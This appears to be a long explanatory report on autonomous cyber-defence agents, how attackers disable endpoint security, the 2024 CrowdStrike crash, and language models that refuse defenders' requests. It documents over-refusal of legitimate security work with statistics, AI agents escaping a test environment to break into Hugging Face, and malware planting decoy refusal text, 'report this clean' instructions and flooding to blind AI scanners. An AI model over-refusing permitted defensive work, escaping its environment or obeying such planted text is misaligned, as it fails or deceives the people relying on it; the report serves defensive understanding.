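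With three actions and two possible outcomes for each, this tree has six branches after one move and 1,296 after four. A real agent might have thousands of actions, so it would have to ignore most of the tree. In an emergency, the agent takes one of the first plans it finds rather than searching for a better one. This prevents it from getting stuck, but an attacker who can fake an emergency can rush its choice. The planner can request a more precise estimate of the state, but that won't help if malware has falsified the readings used to make it.

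The action component has administrator privileges. It performs each action completely or not at all, so that an interruption doesn't leave the machine half repaired. It then checks separately whether the command ran and whether the machine changed as expected. The second check could reveal firewall tampering that the first would miss. If something has gone wrong, the agent adjusts the action or asks other agents or a human for help. Kott and colleagues have not worked out how several agents would revise a shared plan while carrying it out.

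### Asking other agents for help

Agents identify one another with cryptographic keys they receive in advance, and send encrypted messages hidden in ordinary traffic. If the command centre doesn't answer, the agent decides locally. De Lucia and colleagues illustrate this with an invented 28-second scenario. The times are only examples, but the scenario shows the order in which the agent would act.

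An agent called Blue-17 detects suspicious activity after 0.2 seconds and requests instructions from the command centre. After three seconds without a reply, it contacts two neighbouring agents. They receive the message, but no answer reaches Blue-17, and at ten seconds it stops waiting. Because its confidence in the diagnosis is low, it moves the malware into a decoy environment and monitors it there instead of deleting it. This is a sensible choice for a defender that is cut off, because it can reverse the move if the diagnosis turns out to be wrong. Waiting for replies takes up most of the 12 seconds before the agent acts, so jamming gives the malware extra time but doesn't stop the defence.

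At 23 seconds a reply arrives from one neighbour, Blue-23, with an invalid signature. Blue-17 concludes that Blue-23 is compromised, quarantines it and overwrites it with a fresh copy of itself. This is much harder to justify, because an invalid signature shows only that the message isn't authentic. Somebody else may have sent it in Blue-23's name, or interference may have damaged it on the way. An attacker who understood the rule could send forged replies and make the defenders destroy each other. If an attacker had stolen Blue-23's keys, Blue-17 could make the opposite mistake and trust false advice. The scenario also goes beyond the main architecture, which allows destructive actions only on the agent's own computer.

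Kott and colleagues suggest that agents also judge one another by past behaviour and request proof that a neighbour's software is intact. A security chip would provide this proof by recording the software's fingerprint, but it does so only when the machine starts, so malware that alters the agent later can go unnoticed. The group calls for new methods of checking an agent while it runs.

### Learning from an enemy

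The architecture lets an agent learn from experience, which an attacker can also exploit. In one of the group's sketches, the agent stores each past episode as a sequence of actions, with a score for how well it turned out. For example, if the agent's last two actions match the start of an episode that scored 0.83, and the minimum score is 0.75, it repeats the rest of that episode. An attacker who hides the damage from a bad response can make that response score well, so the agent may repeat it.

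A compromised agent can also pass on false lessons that leave its neighbours more exposed. Kott and colleagues propose that the command centre compare reports from several sources, but this requires a connection that the agent has to work without. A more robust option is to switch off learning during a mission, or to let the agent record new experience without acting on it. This stops the enemy from retraining the agent, but also prevents the agent from adapting to new malware. Even without false data, an agent can learn the wrong lesson from jamming. De Lucia and colleagues warn that Blue-17 might learn that asking its command centre is pointless, and stop trying.

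### The prototypes

An international working group built a first prototype, AICAproto21, in 2021. *Case Study A* (Blakely, Horsthemke and colleagues, 2023) reports that the prototype could respond with a defensive action when alerted to an attack. The builders concentrated on the framework, so they covered few scenarios and left the components for representing knowledge and reasoning to future work. The demonstration is evidence that the basic loop from alert to action works, but it is little evidence of whether the agent would survive an attack on itself.

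The prototype ran as several containers, packages that keep programs apart but normally share the host's operating system. Containers alone would therefore not provide the separation that De Lucia and her co-authors want. Blakely and colleagues expect that running several at once would put a heavy load on a small device such as a drone, and they ask whether a single purpose-built program would be worth the extra work.

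Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, tested its own AICA prototype in November 2022 at Cyber Coalition, a NATO exercise in Estonia. Six teams had to set up computer systems and a simulated power grid for an imaginary military base and keep them running. The teams worked remotely from different countries and attacked one another throughout. A power cut of more than ten minutes could take critical systems offline. Three teams had the prototype, which mapped the connections between attack patterns, network traffic and targets and advised users what to do next.

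All six teams kept their grids online, so this result can't show whether the prototype helped. The agent also advised people who were there to act on its advice, whereas the case for AICA rests on situations where nobody is available. Argonne's account doesn't mention any attempt to blind or disable the agent.

In *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (2019), Théron and Kott, who helped design the agent, describe its architecture as very preliminary and put daily military use at least 10 to 15 years away, or 2029 at the earliest. The NATO group's development plan leaves stealth and trustworthiness to its third and last phase, after about five years of other work.

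### Learned defenders with unreliable data

One way to train such an agent is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and learns which ones score best. When their sensors work, defenders trained this way can far outperform those that follow simple rules. *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) compared three learned defenders with two rule-based ones on small simulated networks. The attacker disrupted critical servers an average of 2, 29 and 99 times per game against the learned defenders, and 837 and 964 times against the rule-based ones.

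The networks came from an extended version of CAGE 2, a popular simulator for training network defenders. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a defender in the standard version sees 52 bits, four for each of 13 machines. An attacker could hide one compromised machine completely by falsifying at most four bits.

The scoring can create a weakness too. In the 2025 experiment, the defender lost 1 point each time it restored a machine and 10 points each time the attacker disrupted a critical server. If we ignore other penalties, restoring a suspicious machine raises the defender's expected score whenever it has more than a 10% chance of preventing one disruption. A defender scored this way should react to fairly weak evidence, and an attacker who could plant false alerts might keep it busy restoring healthy machines.

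According to the 2025 survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, falsified observations are among the most studied attacks on reinforcement learning. Some of these attacks steer the program towards behaviour the attacker has chosen. Few published experiments test network defenders against these attacks, and the closest recent ones use random errors.

Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026), in *The MAL Simulator*, used reinforcement learning to train defenders on a simulated copy of a practice network and compared them with a simple rule. When every alert was correct, the rule was the most efficient. When some alerts were false and others were missing, one of the learned defenders did best, which is encouraging for a system that has to work with damaged sensors. But the defenders did significantly worse when the researchers replaced the scripted attackers with one that was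 also trained by reinforcement learning, though this attacker did not tamper with the alerts.

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) makes a similar comparison in two-hour episodes on an emulated network with real monitoring software. One of its learned defenders trained with a 1% chance of a false alert and a 1% chance of a missed one for each step of an attack. The rule-based defender responds wherever it sees a sign of attack, so each false alert can trigger an unnecessary response. If the rule-based defender in the simulator works similarly, this would explain why it lost its lead when alerts became unreliable.

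A 1% error rate is a mild test compared with an attack on the sensors. Suppose that an intrusion has five visible steps and the defender misses each with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The chance that it misses at least one is

$$1-0.99^5 \approx 0.049$$

or about 5%, but the chance that it misses all five is one in ten billion. An attacker who controls the machine's reporting can hide all five. Training on random errors teaches a defender to cope with gaps in the evidence, and it may be no help when the evidence is gone.

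Delay is a separate problem. In the cyber-range evaluation, the system checked for new alerts every 30 seconds, so Blue-17's entire 28-second scenario could take place between two checks. In the MAL simulator, attackers and defenders take turns, so doing well there doesn't show that a defender can react in time on a real network.

### The agent as a target

An attacker who captures an AICA could use it to install and remove software, change user accounts and delete files. In the full design, the agent also sits between the machine's network services and the outside world, so the attacker could inspect or redirect their traffic. If the captured agent could copy itself, as Blue-17 does, it might also overwrite healthy agents on other machines.

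The designers' first defence is to hide the agent, since malware can't easily attack what it can't find. The agent would stay quiet, disguise its messages and plant fake files and services to mislead intruders. Hiding is likely to work better against malware that doesn't expect an AICA than against an enemy who has studied one. It also conflicts with the agent's other duties, because reading sensors, exchanging messages with neighbours and repairing the machine all leave traces.

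De Lucia and colleagues also suggest limiting what the agent may do. It could copy itself to another device only if a certain number of other machines approve, and it should delete itself if it ends up outside its own network. The approval rule can still hold after an attacker captures one agent, because the other machines enforce it. The deletion rule is weaker because a captured agent may ignore it. An attacker could also make a healthy agent delete itself by making it appear to have left its network. De Lucia and colleagues say the effects of these limits need more research.

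Kott and colleagues also argue that any harm the agent might do has to be weighed against the death and destruction the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that an AICA will break something by mistake, but a poor one to the worry about capture, because it assumes the defenders still control the agent. To guard against capture, the designers need the hardware separation and the checks on running software, and neither prototype's published results show that these work.

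Théron and Kott warn that the security software already on a machine may stop or destroy an AICA unless the two are compatible. The owner could configure that software to ignore the agent, but malware that passed for the agent would then be ignored too.

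## Security software that attackers switch off first

Most company computers run endpoint detection and response (EDR), the security software that might mistake an AICA for malware. An endpoint is any laptop, server or other computer at the edge of a network. EDR records activity on each endpoint, reports it to a central service and can stop programs. It runs on millions of machines, and criminals now routinely try to disable it before they do anything likely to be noticed.

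### How EDR works

Windows and other operating systems run software at two levels. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where each can reach only the memory and files that the system allows. The kernel, the core of the operating system, has complete control over the machine. Drivers extend the operating system, usually so that it can work with hardware such as a printer or a graphics card. Many drivers run inside the kernel with the same control, and most EDR products install at least one of these.

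CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), which the American security company wrote after its product failed, describes how one such system works. The system's driver observes programs starting and files being written, changed or deleted. The software on the machine filters these events and stores them with the links between them, so it can judge each new event in context. For example, a word processor normally opens files, but it doesn't normally start a second program that rewrites every document on the disk.

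CrowdStrike's software runs two kinds of detection on each computer. Machine-learning models, included in each release of the software, look for signs of malicious programs and behaviour. The software also uses pattern-matching rules, which CrowdStrike's analysts write and the company sends from its cloud whenever a new method of attack appears. The company improves the models using its analysts' findings and the reports its cloud service collects from all the computers. A computer that loses its internet connection keeps its models and the last rules it received, but nobody can monitor it through the cloud service.

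Security software has to act early to stop a program. Pavel Yosifovich, a Windows specialist, told Channel Dive that Windows can notify a kernel driver while a program is being created, and the driver can end the program before it does anything. User-mode software has traditionally received the notice afterwards, which may be too late if the program can do its damage quickly. CrowdStrike also loads its driver early in the start-up sequence to catch malware that launches before ordinary programs do.

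### Ending it, freezing it or cutting it off

An attacker who ends the EDR software removes a sensor and an actuator at once. If he freezes it instead, the software still appears in the list of running programs but no longer reacts. He can also leave it running and block its connection to the cloud. The models on the machine may then still stop familiar malware, but the analysts suffer a loss of view, and they can't send a command to isolate the machine. (Where a language model does the analysts' work, an attacker may also try to stop it with text planted in the malware.)

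Attackers usually switch off security software so that they can run ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. A program that rewrites thousands of files in a few minutes is very hard to hide. According to ESET, a Slovak security company, criminals seldom try to hide it, because they often release new versions of their encryption programs and disguising each one would take more work than switching off the defences just before it runs.

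By that point the attacker usually has administrator privileges, which let him install and remove software. The machine can't distinguish its real administrator from an attacker who has the password, so EDR products have tamper protection, which prevents even an administrator from stopping them in the ordinary way. To get past it, the attacker looks for a way into the kernel.

Windows is supposed to load only drivers with a valid digital signature. Attackers get around this by installing a legitimate signed driver with a known flaw, which they exploit to gain kernel privileges. Elastic Security Labs' *What's new in Elastic Defend*, a vendor's account of its own product, concedes that security tools can no longer reliably protect a machine once attackers have this access.

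EDR software depends on the kernel for all its information. The kernel notifies it when a program starts, gives it processor time and carries its messages to the network. An attacker who controls the kernel can turn off the notifications, so that the software keeps running but receives no events. The attacker can also tamper with any extra check that the defender adds at the same level. A second EDR product would not help much, because it would rely on the same kernel and the attacker could disable both together.

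### What ESET counted

In March 2026 ESET published a study of the tools that criminals use to disable EDR. It had detected almost 90 of them in real attacks by ransomware groups large and small. Of these, 54 exploited a total of 35 vulnerable drivers. Another seven were scripts that misused Windows' own administrative functions, and 15 were freely available programs, mostly utilities for removing malware that hides in the kernel. ESET gives no breakdown of the rest, though it describes a smaller but growing class of tools that freeze EDR or block its communication without entering the kernel. It reports that ransomware groups adopted some of these within days.

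The figures come from ESET's telemetry (the reports its products send back) and its investigations of break-ins. Each tool counts once, whether ESET saw it a single time or criminals use it every week. The figures don't show what share of ransomware attacks involve such a tool, or how often the tool works. ESET also sees mainly its own customers' machines, and a tool that disabled ESET's software before the software could send a report would tend to be missing from the count.

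ESET sells EDR, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the threat as serious and recommending several layers of protection. But its study also reports that attackers routinely target products like its own, which does little to promote them. ESET has strong evidence that many different tools are in use, since it had samples to examine. Its suspicion that AI helped write some of them has less support. The main example is a tool whose code prints a list of possible fixes, as chatbots often do, and tries several commonly abused drivers until one works. ESET accepts that no forensic test reliably distinguishes AI-assisted code from code written by a human.

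The study also shows that attackers use redundancy. One group routinely brought several of these tools to each break-in, and in recent operations sometimes dozens. Suppose that each tool has a 20% chance of disabling a particular product, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

$$1-0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

or about 89%. In practice the tools are not independent, because several may exploit the same driver, and a defender who blocks that driver stops them all. For once a common cause of failure works in the defender's favour. Unfortunately, ESET found that developers can often swap one driver for another without changing much else in the tool.

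Most people who use these tools need little skill. Many of the 54 driver-based tools are light adaptations of published demonstrations, and criminals can also buy a tool for hundreds to thousands of dollars. ESET knows of no public code behind 24 of the 54 and concludes that their developers wrote them from scratch.

### Making the software harder to stop

Tamper protection still helps against attackers who have only administrator privileges. ESET now associates simple scripts for disabling security software mostly with low-skilled groups, which suggests that the easy methods have stopped working on well-protected machines. Sophos, another vendor, explains in *Standing on the Windows platform, waiting for change* (2024) that its drivers are partly meant to keep the product working when parts of the operating system are compromised. A driver can do this against an intruder in user mode, but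 it has no higher privileges than an intruder in the kernel.

A driver blocklist tries to keep intruders out of the kernel by refusing to load drivers with known flaws. Help Net Security's *Elastic Defend now covers 800+ vulnerable drivers* (2026) reports that Elastic began generating such rules automatically in 2023, starting with 65, and now covers more than 800 drivers. Elastic draws on three public sources because none is complete. Attackers learn about a flawed driver on the day it becomes public, so a vendor that waits for its next product release to block it may leave customers exposed long after that.

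These rules only recognise drivers that somebody has reported. Elastic therefore also flags any driver that appears in a customer's network for the first time, but most new drivers are presumably harmless, so somebody has to pick out the ones that aren't. ESET describes two further gaps. In February 2025 the security company Check Point showed that attackers had made over 2,500 variants of a single flawed driver, all of which still passed the signature check. A year later another company, Huntress, investigated a break-in that used a driver whose certificate had expired and been revoked.

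A stricter blocklist can disrupt businesses, because the drivers are real products and some businesses depend on them. A hospital that blocks every suspicious driver may disable a scanner it needs. ESET adds that blocking a driver stops the attacker only at the last moment, when he already has high privileges and may be seconds from starting the encryption. He will probably try another tool, so the block is most useful if it also prompts a human defender to investigate the machine.

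The hypervisor protects a computer from below the kernel. This layer of software uses processor features to divide the computer into separate areas, and it can keep some of them out of the operating system's control. This resembles the hardware separation that AICA's designers want for their agent. Windows uses the hypervisor to isolate important processes and, in a feature called memory integrity, to prevent malicious code from running in protected parts of the system. An attacker in the kernel then can't change everything. But a flawed driver with a valid signature is not malicious code, so Windows still needs a blocklist to keep it out.

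The protection also has to be on. Windows Central's *Windows 11 is getting a security checkup* notes that these features have existed for years, but that users have had trouble telling whether they are on, and that older computers may not support them all. In 2022 Microsoft told gamers how to turn off memory integrity to make games run faster, according to Mynavi News' *Windows 11に新セキュリティ機能、設定によってはアプリが起動できなくなる可能性* (2026). Microsoft is now testing a single check of eight such protections, which it expects to release generally in 2027. The check can produce a proof backed by the computer's hardware, so a remote server doesn't have to rely on the computer's own report of its condition. A pass shows that the protections are on, but an intruder may still have bypassed them.

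### Evidence from outside the machine

If an intruder can defeat any defence on a machine, some of the evidence has to be kept elsewhere. The simplest precaution is to send each record off the machine as soon as it is created. Suppose a computer sends its records once a minute, and an attacker needs ten seconds between installing a flawed driver and ending the EDR software. There is only a one in six chance that a batch will leave during those ten seconds. Otherwise, the record of the driver may still be on the machine, where the attacker can erase it. If the software sends each record immediately, the record of the installation will be stored elsewhere before he can erase it, unless he has already blocked the connection.

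The attacker can still reach anything that the software filters out or stores only locally. The central store also needs separate passwords, or an attacker with the company's administrator accounts can delete the copies there too. Even a complete record won't save the files by itself. ESET stresses that a detection during a ransomware attack is useful only if people respond at once, because the intruder is also a person and adapts to whatever blocks him.

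A separate network sensor is useful alongside EDR because it fails for different reasons. It can monitor traffic to and from the machine without relying on the machine's own software, so an attacker who has taken over a laptop can't stop it from counting the laptop's connections. The sensor detects much less than EDR does. It can't observe programs starting, most of the traffic it monitors is encrypted, and a program that encrypts files on the laptop's own disk may produce no traffic at all.

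Defenders can also treat it as a warning sign when a device stops reporting. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced a Defender dashboard that shows which devices are inactive or have trouble communicating with the cloud, with a public preview due in the weeks after 17 November. But computers stop reporting all the time. The number of connected CrowdStrike sensors normally varies by about 1% from week to week, and individual laptops go to sleep far more often than this figure suggests.

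A computer that is still sending network traffic after its security software has stopped reporting deserves immediate attention. In a company with 10,000 computers, for example, 200 might stop reporting on an ordinary day because their owners have closed them. If an attacker silences the security software on five more, only about 2% of the silent machines are under attack, and nobody will examine all 205 in time. But if a network sensor shows that only nine of them are still sending traffic, including the five under attack, a small team can check those nine in minutes.

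Frozen security software is harder to catch if one part of it keeps reporting that all is well after the part that analyses events has stopped. Defenders could detect this by running a harmless test program at random times and checking that the software reports it. The faint signal that exposes replayed sensor readings works on the same principle.

A rule that automatically disconnects every machine whose security software stops reporting fails closed. If a hospital used it, an attacker could take the hospital's computers offline by silencing that software, and a fault in the software could do the same.

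### The crash of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty set of detection rules that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026). The affected devices included computers at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services. Channel Dive puts the losses of the 500 largest American companies alone at more than $5 billion.

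The fault began in February 2024, when CrowdStrike added a new type of rule to detect attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The definition of the new type listed 21 inputs, but the software on each computer supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for months because every rule accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never tried to read it. One of the rules sent in July required a particular value, and the software tried to read the missing input from memory it had no valid access to.

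Such an error normally ends only the program it occurs in, but because this one occurred in the kernel, it stopped the whole computer. Since CrowdStrike's driver loads early during start-up, a computer that restarted could crash again before it could download the correction. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty rules after 78 minutes, as Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports, but it took ten days for about 99% of the company's Windows sensors to come back online.

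CrowdStrike's checks did not catch the mistake. The program that validated new rules also assumed that the software would supply 21 inputs, and the tests passed because they used rules that accepted anything in the 21st place. None of this involved the machine-learning models, which CrowdStrike describes as separate from the rules that failed.

The update was a common-cause failure, so a bank could lose a main server and its identical backup within the same hour. CrowdStrike has since corrected the input count, made the software check that an input exists before reading it, and given customers more control over when they receive new rules.

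CrowdStrike also now sends rules out in stages, moving on to a larger group only if the first shows no problems. If the July update had gone first to 1% of the computers that eventually crashed, and CrowdStrike had stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed. The drawback is that the last group waits longest for protection against a new attack. Vendors also face pressure to release rules quickly, as Elastic's promise to deploy its driver rules instantly shows. Short stages, perhaps an hour for an urgent rule, would be a sensible compromise, because a fault that crashes computers becomes obvious almost immediately.

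### Moving security software out of the core

Four months after the crash, Microsoft (2024) announced that security vendors in its partner programme would have to release updates gradually, and that it was developing ways for their products to run outside the kernel. It promised selected partners a private preview in July 2025 (Microsoft, *The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025). The resulting Windows endpoint security platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026 (Microsoft, *What's next*, 2026).

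With the new platform, Windows itself does the sensitive work in the kernel and passes information to a security product in user mode. ilSoftware's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* explains that the first version covers files, programs, the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) and the system's internal references to these resources. When Windows reports an event, the product applies its own detection rules and, in supported cases, can ask Windows to block the action. If a product or one of its rules causes trouble during start-up, Windows has ways to recover. A mistake like CrowdStrike's would then be more likely to stop one program than the whole computer.

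Hardly any of the protection on customers' machines has moved to the platform yet. Bitdefender's free antivirus and Sophos's endpoint product were due to support it by the end of 2026. CrowdStrike plans to add support in the first quarter of 2027, when Microsoft plans to preview it in Defender. ESET plans support for February 2027, and SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI for the first half of that year. Vendors that support the platform may still keep their kernel drivers. CrowdStrike presents the platform as an addition to its kernel protections, and Microsoft has not banned kernel drivers. A faulty security driver could therefore still crash a Windows computer in late 2026.

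Vendors have legitimate reasons to hesitate about moving their products into user mode. Jeff Tang, an independent Windows security consultant, told Channel Dive before the release that a product in user mode has only the same capabilities as the malware it is trying to stop, so each can attack the other on equal terms. User-mode software also takes longer to reach the system's functions, and customers who notice the delay may turn protections off. The platform's blocking function addresses part of the old timing problem. Independent testers will have to establish whether products that rely on it can resist an attacker who freezes them.

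The move could eventually leave attackers with fewer flawed drivers to exploit, if security vendors need fewer drivers that can end protected programs. Several of the drivers that ESET found in criminals' tools came from antivirus and other security products, which had that power so that they could remove malware. The old drivers remain in circulation, however, so blocklists still have to keep them out.

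Vendors that give up their own drivers will all depend on Microsoft's code for what their products can detect and block. Microsoft can test one shared component more thoroughly than eight companies can test eight separate ones, and most faults in a single vendor's product should do less damage. But a flaw in the shared component could blind several competing products at once, including two that a cautious customer had bought because they were different.

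## Language models that refuse to analyse an attack

EDR and similar tools record far more than people can read, so security teams use large language models to pick out the few alerts in a day's records that need attention, piece together an intruder's movements from thousands of log entries, or explain what a suspicious file is meant to do. The model then does part of the decision-maker's job, but it can stop doing so even if nobody attacks it, because the companies that run the most capable models block requests that look like hacking.

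A defender who wants to use a language model to understand an intruder's program has to submit the same text as a criminal who wants help with that program. Nothing in the code or the log shows which of them submitted it.

### Where a refusal comes from

Developers train language models to decline certain requests, and many providers add a separate safety filter. The filter checks the model's input and output, and substitutes a refusal if either seems to concern a forbidden subject. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, describes tests at the software company JFrog in which the model had already begun to point out malicious code when the filter deleted its answer.

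A provider can turn off the filter for a customer it trusts, but a trained refusal remains until the developer retrains the model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledges that the company's filters can block legitimate defensive work. It adds that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, still declines some security requests when the filters are off.

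When a model refuses a request, a person can rephrase it or do the work by hand, but an automated system needs a rule for what to do next. If the system counts a missing answer as "nothing found", it fails open and lets the file through.

### Hugging Face's response in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the company's response. A language model that sorts the company's security alerts helped detect the intrusion. The team then wanted to use language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The models would put the events in order, list the passwords and keys the attacker had touched, extract traces that would identify the attacker elsewhere, and separate real damage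 from decoys.

The team first sent this material to hosted models, which run on their providers' computers. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it. The team ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, so no provider's filter could block the requests, and the stolen credentials in the log did not have to leave the company. Hugging Face reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

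This is Hugging Face's own account, and the comparison with "days" is an estimate. The company doesn't report how many requests failed or how long the switch took. The blocks interrupted the reconstruction of the attack after the company had already detected it, and the account doesn't show that they delayed containment. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) credits GLM-5.2 with the detection as well, but Hugging Face mentions the model only in connection with the later analysis.

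Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and its chief executive has opposed restrictions on them, so the lesson suits the company's interests. A post-mortem from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, relies on a first-hand account from Hugging Face's responders, so it is not independent confirmation. Still, the company had little reason to invent the refusals, and other defenders report the same problem. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes high refusal rates across the leading models.

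A fast analysis also isn't necessarily reliable. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of the post-mortem, writes for the training organisation SANS that the attacking agents had filled the log with monologues and with test code that looked like rootkits (malware that hides deep in an operating system). The language model helped the responders find out what had happened, but they still couldn't distinguish this code from real rootkits, so they rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies.

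### How often models refuse defenders

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 language-model requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The study covers Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. They counted a response as a refusal if it flatly denied the request, deflected it (for example, by advising the user to consult a professional) or was too general to act on.

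The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The models refused 43.8% of requests for system hardening (closing a computer's weak points before an attacker finds them), 34.3% of those for malware analysis and none of those for log analysis.

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. The terms themselves may not have caused the difference, because requests containing them may also have asked for riskier things. Campbell and colleagues found that a short list of such terms, combined with claims of authorisation, predicted refusals hardly better than chance, while a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning predicted them well. The models appear to have refused requests that resembled harmful material in general, as a defender's questions about an attack often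 will.

The models refused students more often when they said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests with a statement such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) and 11.6% of those without one. When the researchers removed the statements, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. But they describe rephrasing requests that the models had already refused, and some of those might have been accepted unchanged on a second try. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, was for requests that combined suspicious terms with a claim of authorisation, but judging by the published percentages, there were only about ten such requests.

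Criminals also claim to be authorised, and Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to treat the claim as a trick. A typed claim proves nothing, so a model is right to give it no weight, but it shouldn't count the claim against the person. Doing so could cause serious problems for autonomous agents, because their standing instructions usually describe them as authorised defenders.

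An agent may also need several answers in a row. Suppose that it has to analyse a piece of malware and then harden the infected machine, and that each request fails at the rate in the study, independently of the other. The chance that it completes both is

$$(1-0.343)\times(1-0.438) \approx 0.37$$

or about 37%. A student could reword the request, but an agent whose builders didn't plan for refusals might simply report the job as done.

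All three models date from 2024, and providers have since changed their models and filters. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, published a newer measurement in August 2026. It gave models 80,054 simulated log records from a company's network and asked them to judge whether the data was real or artificial. Each model reviewed the records in four roles, such as threat hunter and network forensics analyst, and could retry a limited number of times after a refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol delivered all four reports in every round at all six levels of reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 5 had no refusals at the two lowest levels and five at the highest.

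Anthropic's Fable did much worse. Its safeguards blocked 21 of 31 attempts, even though Talos used an account that Anthropic had verified as belonging to security professionals, so Talos left Fable out of its main comparison. The numbers are small and come from one task, log review, but the older study found no refusals for that task. The results may differ because the students asked questions about logs, whereas Talos and Hugging Face supplied the logs themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable also performed very differently on identical data, which suggests that defenders learn little from an average refusal rate and have to test the particular product, with its current filter, on their own material.

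### Malware written to be refused

An attacker can provoke a refusal on purpose. ESET found an example, which it named GuardBreaker, in a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script (text that the computer ignores when it runs the program) contained a decoy request on a subject that developers train models to refuse. An AI scanner that stopped there would never examine the rest of the script, which downloaded further malware.

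Socket, a company that looks for malware in software packages, found similar material together with fake instructions at the start of a malicious file. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Socket's conclusion that the trick can work on weak scanners, which feed the start of a file to a model without clearly marking it as untrusted. Detection methods that don't use a language model still work.

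ESET also lists other attempts to manipulate scanners. One file contained an instruction for any model that read it to report the package as clean, which is a form of deception similar to sensor spoofing. Another used flooding, repeating a short phrase tens of thousands of times so that the model might fill its context window before it reached the malicious code. GuardBreaker is closest to jamming, since it is meant to leave the defender with no answer.

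These finds are good evidence that attackers are trying to stop AI scanners, but not that they have succeeded. ESET names no victim whose scanner refused to analyse GuardBreaker and then let it through, and the decoy doesn't prove that the target in Ukraine used an AI scanner. UAC-0099 may have added the decoy just in case, as adding it takes almost no effort.

Cohen's tests at JFrog show that the trick can work on some commercial models. He submitted one malicious package containing a decoy of this kind to several models in the ways that people normally use them. Claude's filter blocked the analysis in every set-up. Gemini's filter blocked it through the programming interface, which automated scanners use, but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the malicious code and the decoy. The results come from one file in June 2026,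 and Cohen expects them to change as vendors adjust their filters. He did not measure how many companies run a scanner that would mistake the refusal for a clean result.

### Why providers keep the filters

An answer that helps a defender may help a criminal just as much, which makes it hard for providers to decide what a model should refuse. Anthropic describes making safeguards both strong and precise enough as a major challenge. Criminals do seek this help, and filters don't always stop them. Cisco Talos examined records of prompts left behind on computers and found that attackers had bypassed filters to get help with malicious software.

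The Hugging Face intrusion also supports the providers' case for restrictions. According to Lee's account for SANS, the attacking models' refusals had been reduced for the test. Nobody has shown that ordinary refusals would have prevented the attack, but the incident is a reason for caution about removing restrictions from capable models. Hugging Face itself writes that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

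David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that American companies have no reason to limit their models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily. His argument is strong for log analysis, because any attacker can download GLM-5.2 and so loses very little when a hosted model refuses to read a log. It is weaker for tasks that only the most advanced models can do. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which came out about six months earlier. A filter on the newest hosted models can therefore delay attackers' access to new abilities, perhaps by months, and defenders can use that time to fix weaknesses.

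More precise filters would reduce the conflict. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose judging each request by its technical content. They would weigh how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm could follow, how complex the task is, how much the answer would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests. A request to put an intruder's past commands in order would presumably pass, because the intruder already has the commands, while a request to turn a known flaw into a working attack would get closer scrutiny.

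Campbell and colleagues would prefer models to analyse the user's intent using more of the conversation. Intent separates a defender from a criminal, but a criminal can pose convincingly as a defender. Judging the content instead avoids that problem, but it can't settle cases where the content is dangerous and the user is honest. For those, the provider needs evidence from outside the conversation about who is asking.

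### Verified access for defenders

Providers now check the identity of some security professionals and loosen the filters on their accounts. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes how vetted defenders get fewer refusals for work such as malware analysis, while safeguards still block credential theft and attacks on other people's systems. In August 2026 OpenAI divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around its general models for approved defenders, and Daybreak Red gives access to a model trained further for security research.

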